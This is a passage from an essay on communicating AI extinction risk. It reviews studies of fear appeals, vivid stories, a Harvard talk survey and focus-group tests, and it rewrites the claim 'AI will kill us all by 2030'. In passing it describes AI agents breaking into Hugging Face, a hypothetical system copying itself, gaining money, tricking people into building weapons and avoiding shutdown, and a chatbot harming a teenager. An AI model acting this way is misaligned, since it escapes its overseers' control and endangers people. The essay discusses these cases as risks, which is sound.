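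In these studies, stories did not have to be about extinction to affect readers. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia became more concerned after reading any of several stories about harm from AI, and attributes the differences in the stories' effects to how vivid readers found them. Specialists are harder to persuade. One of the passages Field gave AI professionals, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had no clear effect on their views.

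A real event may work better than a story or an authority. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripts on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified and no longer saw talk of catastrophe as scaremongering.

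That fits the idea that people lacked an example. But the firm also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it did not randomly assign people to the two versions. Its report gives no group sizes. And if the break-in made listeners think extinction was likely, they drew a stronger conclusion than it supports.

### An evening at Harvard

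On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

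The audience answered in bands, such as 40 to 60%, so these figures are midpoints. The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order, so a few people crossing the 60% line can move it by 20 points. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. People who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points for those who had heard a great deal. The average among the ten self-described experts fell by 4 points, but only two of them changed bands.

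The evening is a weak guide to what such a talk would do elsewhere. People had chosen to attend, and their starting median of 50% was far above the public's. About 180 came and 129 answered the first survey, but 40 of those could not be matched to a second one. If unconvinced listeners were more likely to leave early, the remaining 89 would exaggerate the effect. There was no control group, such as an audience who heard a critic of the book or who answered twice without hearing a talk, so social pressure or second thoughts could account for part of the rise. There was no follow-up survey a month later. The speaker was also one of the two people who analysed the results.

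The question also differed from the forecasts of September 2026. It covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and gave no deadline, and respondents had to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. Someone could answer 70% and still think extinction within ten years unlikely if they expected governments to step in or the technology to take longer.

### Fear and something to do about it

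Researchers have tested frightening messages for decades, many of them about health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. On average, people who received a more frightening message scored 0.29 of a standard deviation higher on the recommended attitude, intention or behaviour than people who received a milder message or none. A random person from the first group would score higher than a random person from the second about 58% of the time. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that they could carry out the recommended response and that it would work, and 0.21 when it didn't. The researchers found no conditions in which fear backfired.

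Efficacy is the belief that an effective response exists and that one can take part in it. Some psychologists think it matters even more than those averages suggest. In *Threatening Communication* (2013), Peters, Ruiter and Kok considered only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. In those experiments, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. A smoker who learns that cigarettes will kill her and that a clinic can help her quit has a reason to call the clinic. If she thinks she can't quit, the easiest way to relieve her fear is to avoid thinking about the danger.

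Johanna's results are partly consistent with this. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hope article, although the differences between the three could have been chance. Those readers also thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible, and both beliefs were associated with stronger support. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was highest among readers of the fear article. She used only one article for each emotion, so something else about the writing could explain the differences. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

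AI extinction is also a harder case than smoking because individuals can't protect themselves from it. They can sign a petition, but the response works only if companies, their own government and probably several foreign governments also act. In Engagious's focus groups, some liberals expected companies to flout any rules, and some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself, although most of those men supported a binding international agreement. A message that only asks such people to write to their senator doesn't answer their main objection.

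In his post, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took the post for a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. His admission may well be honest and important, but readers who wonder what would help learn from it only that one of the leading companies doesn't know.

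Some evidence suggests that frightening messages can reduce belief in a threat among people who think the world is just. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011) gave 97 students a news article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that people generally get what they deserve became more sceptical of global warming after reading the terrible ending. In a second experiment, with 45 people, some participants first unscrambled sentences suggesting that the world is just. After watching frightening videos, these participants were more sceptical than the others and less willing to cut their own emissions. Feinberg and Willer explain that a disaster which kills innocent children contradicts the belief in a just world, and people would sooner doubt the disaster than give up that belief.

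An AI that kills everyone would also contradict the belief that the world is just. But Feinberg and Willer's two samples total only 142 people, which makes it hard to establish an effect that appears in one kind of person and not another. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) had a far larger sample, though also a broader question. It compared 11 short interventions among 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy text increased sharing of information on social media the most, by about 12%. None of the 11 made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less. This doesn't test Feinberg and Willer's explanation, but it gives campaigners another reason not to assume that people who are alarmed, or who even share information, will put in effort later.

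In Johanna's experiment, people who read the fear article were less likely than those who read the control material to rate the risk as extremely low. A large backlash would have made them more likely to do so. A small group with strong beliefs in a just world could still have come to see the risk as lower without noticeably changing the totals.

### Starting from nearer harms

Given their results, Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They think public anger about a chatbot that harmed a teenager could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability for damage and protection for whistleblowers, and that these rules would also help guard against far more dangerous systems. They compare this to the way separate worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy.

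They also admit that it may not happen. A government could respond to the same anger with age limits for chatbots and go no further, which would do nothing about a system that copies itself onto other computers. Whether to campaign on nearer harms therefore depends on the policy a campaigner wants. Participants in the Engagious groups supported all six of the safety measures that the firm described, including incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Someone who wants those measures may not need to mention extinction. Soares, who wants a halt, has to convince people of the larger danger, because few people would accept a halt to protect jobs from software or teenagers from chatbots when milder rules might do.

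A campaign that talks only about jobs also teaches its audience nothing about the extinction forecast. If it doubled the number of people who called AI a priority, it would narrow the gap between belief and priority, but nobody would have learned from it what Hubinger predicts or why. A campaigner who thinks extinction is the main danger but never mentions it also risks looking deceptive when people find out, which would confirm suspicions many listeners already have about campaigners' motives.

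Speakers can begin with nearer harms and then move on to extinction. The script that Engagious recommends starts with present problems, then describes the Hugging Face break-in, then future catastrophe, and ends with specific laws. "The AI safety movement needs normies", published in *Transformer*, similarly connects ordinary worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance with the fear of losing control of AI. In some cases the link is real, since an agent that breaks into a company's network has used abilities that a system escaping human control would need. The link is much looser for a chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager, and a speaker who moves from that example to extinction should explain the steps between.

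### Persuading and informing

Nearly all of these studies count a message as successful if it raises concern. That makes sense if the communicator already knows the audience is too complacent. But if the aim is to help people reach a well-founded view, whether concern should rise or fall depends on where each person starts.

Suppose a speaker has good reasons to put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 10%. One listener starts at 1% and another at 60%. If the speaker explains her reasons well, they might move to 5% and 30%. Both are now closer to her figure, but their average has fallen from 30.5% to 17.5%, so a campaign that tracks average concern would count this as a failure. The wide spread of answers to Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey shows that such audiences exist.

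Kestin and Soares adapted their question for the Harvard audience from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which the median researcher answered 5% without being told to assume that companies go unimpeded. The audience's answers started well above 5% and rose further by the end of the evening. The Harvard survey can't establish whether Soares taught people something that most researchers have missed or moved them further from the truth. Confidence rose most among those who had known least, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after they had spent little more than an hour hearing one speaker's case.

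*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* describes a chatbot that argues for taking AI risk seriously. The chatbot is judged by user ratings on a scale that ends at "completely changed my mind". The piece acknowledges that the people who leave a rating may be unusual. Even with a representative sample, a user who left with a wildly exaggerated estimate of the risk would count as a greater success than one who made a small, justified correction.

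Researchers could measure understanding instead of concern. They could ask people to repeat the forecast a week later with its date and conditions, or to state the best argument against it. They could add a bad argument, as AI Impacts did with music, and check that people are less impressed by it than by the good ones. They could ask people to predict what AI systems will be able to do in six months, and see whether those who read the message predict more accurately than those who didn't.

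A study of medical AI comes closer to this approach. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared the harms listed by people who had read stories and people who hadn't. It measured variety using entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more categories. Entropy was 2.3 in the control group, 2.9 for people who only read a story and 3.7 for people who also discussed one. Those values correspond to about five, eight and 13 equally common kinds of harm. The stories gave people more possibilities to weigh, but no information about how likely each one was.

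### Rewriting "AI will kill us all by 2030"

The sentence "AI will kill us all by 2030" has a date and nothing else that a listener can use. It also claims certainty, which hardly any forecaster would defend. A fuller version has to state how likely the speaker thinks the event is, over what period, on what condition, by what route, what would show her to be wrong or right along the way, and what people could do. With invented numbers, it might read:

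"I think there is about a 5% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2030. Nearly all of that depends on a company building a system that is better than people at almost all mental work. I think there is a 25% chance of that happening by then, and a 20% chance that such a system, if built, kills everyone by the end of 2030. It could copy itself to computers its makers don't control, get money, and pay or trick people into helping it build weapons. I will lower my estimate if people are still doing most AI research at the end of 2028, and raise it if a system avoids being shut down outside a test. Governments could reduce the danger by requiring independent tests before companies train larger systems, and by agreeing on limits that inspectors can verify. You can ask your representative to support both."

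The first number follows from the other two, since 25% of 20% is 5%. A listener who thinks such a system has a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 can substitute that figure and get 1%. She can also see that her disagreement with the speaker is about how fast the technology will develop.

| Part of the statement | Evidence that it helps | Tested on AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | giving a number or range seldom costs much trust | no; weather, climate and other forecasts |
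| Period | people give different answers for 10 and 50 years | in surveys, but not as part of a message |
| Condition | logical: it separates two disagreements | no |
| Mechanism | detail increases belief, sometimes more than it should | partly, in informal polls and stories |
| Observable signs | a real incident made catastrophe more plausible | only in Engagious' focus groups |
| Possible responses | fear appeals work better with efficacy | partly, in Johanna's experiment |

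The response has the strongest experimental support, though most of it comes from studies of risks that individuals can reduce themselves. The mechanism needs the most care, because a long, vivid account may convince the listener simply by being a good story. A short account that includes its probability lets her check the reasoning. The condition and the signs mainly inform the listener, and could easily make the statement less persuasive by showing her how it might turn out to be wrong.

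Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to receive the short sentence, the full statement or an unrelated text. A week later, they would ask participants what probability and date the speaker had given, what their own estimate was, and whether they had contacted a representative. The short sentence might well cause more alarm and the full statement a better memory of the speaker's claim. Campaigners would then have to decide which effect they wanted.
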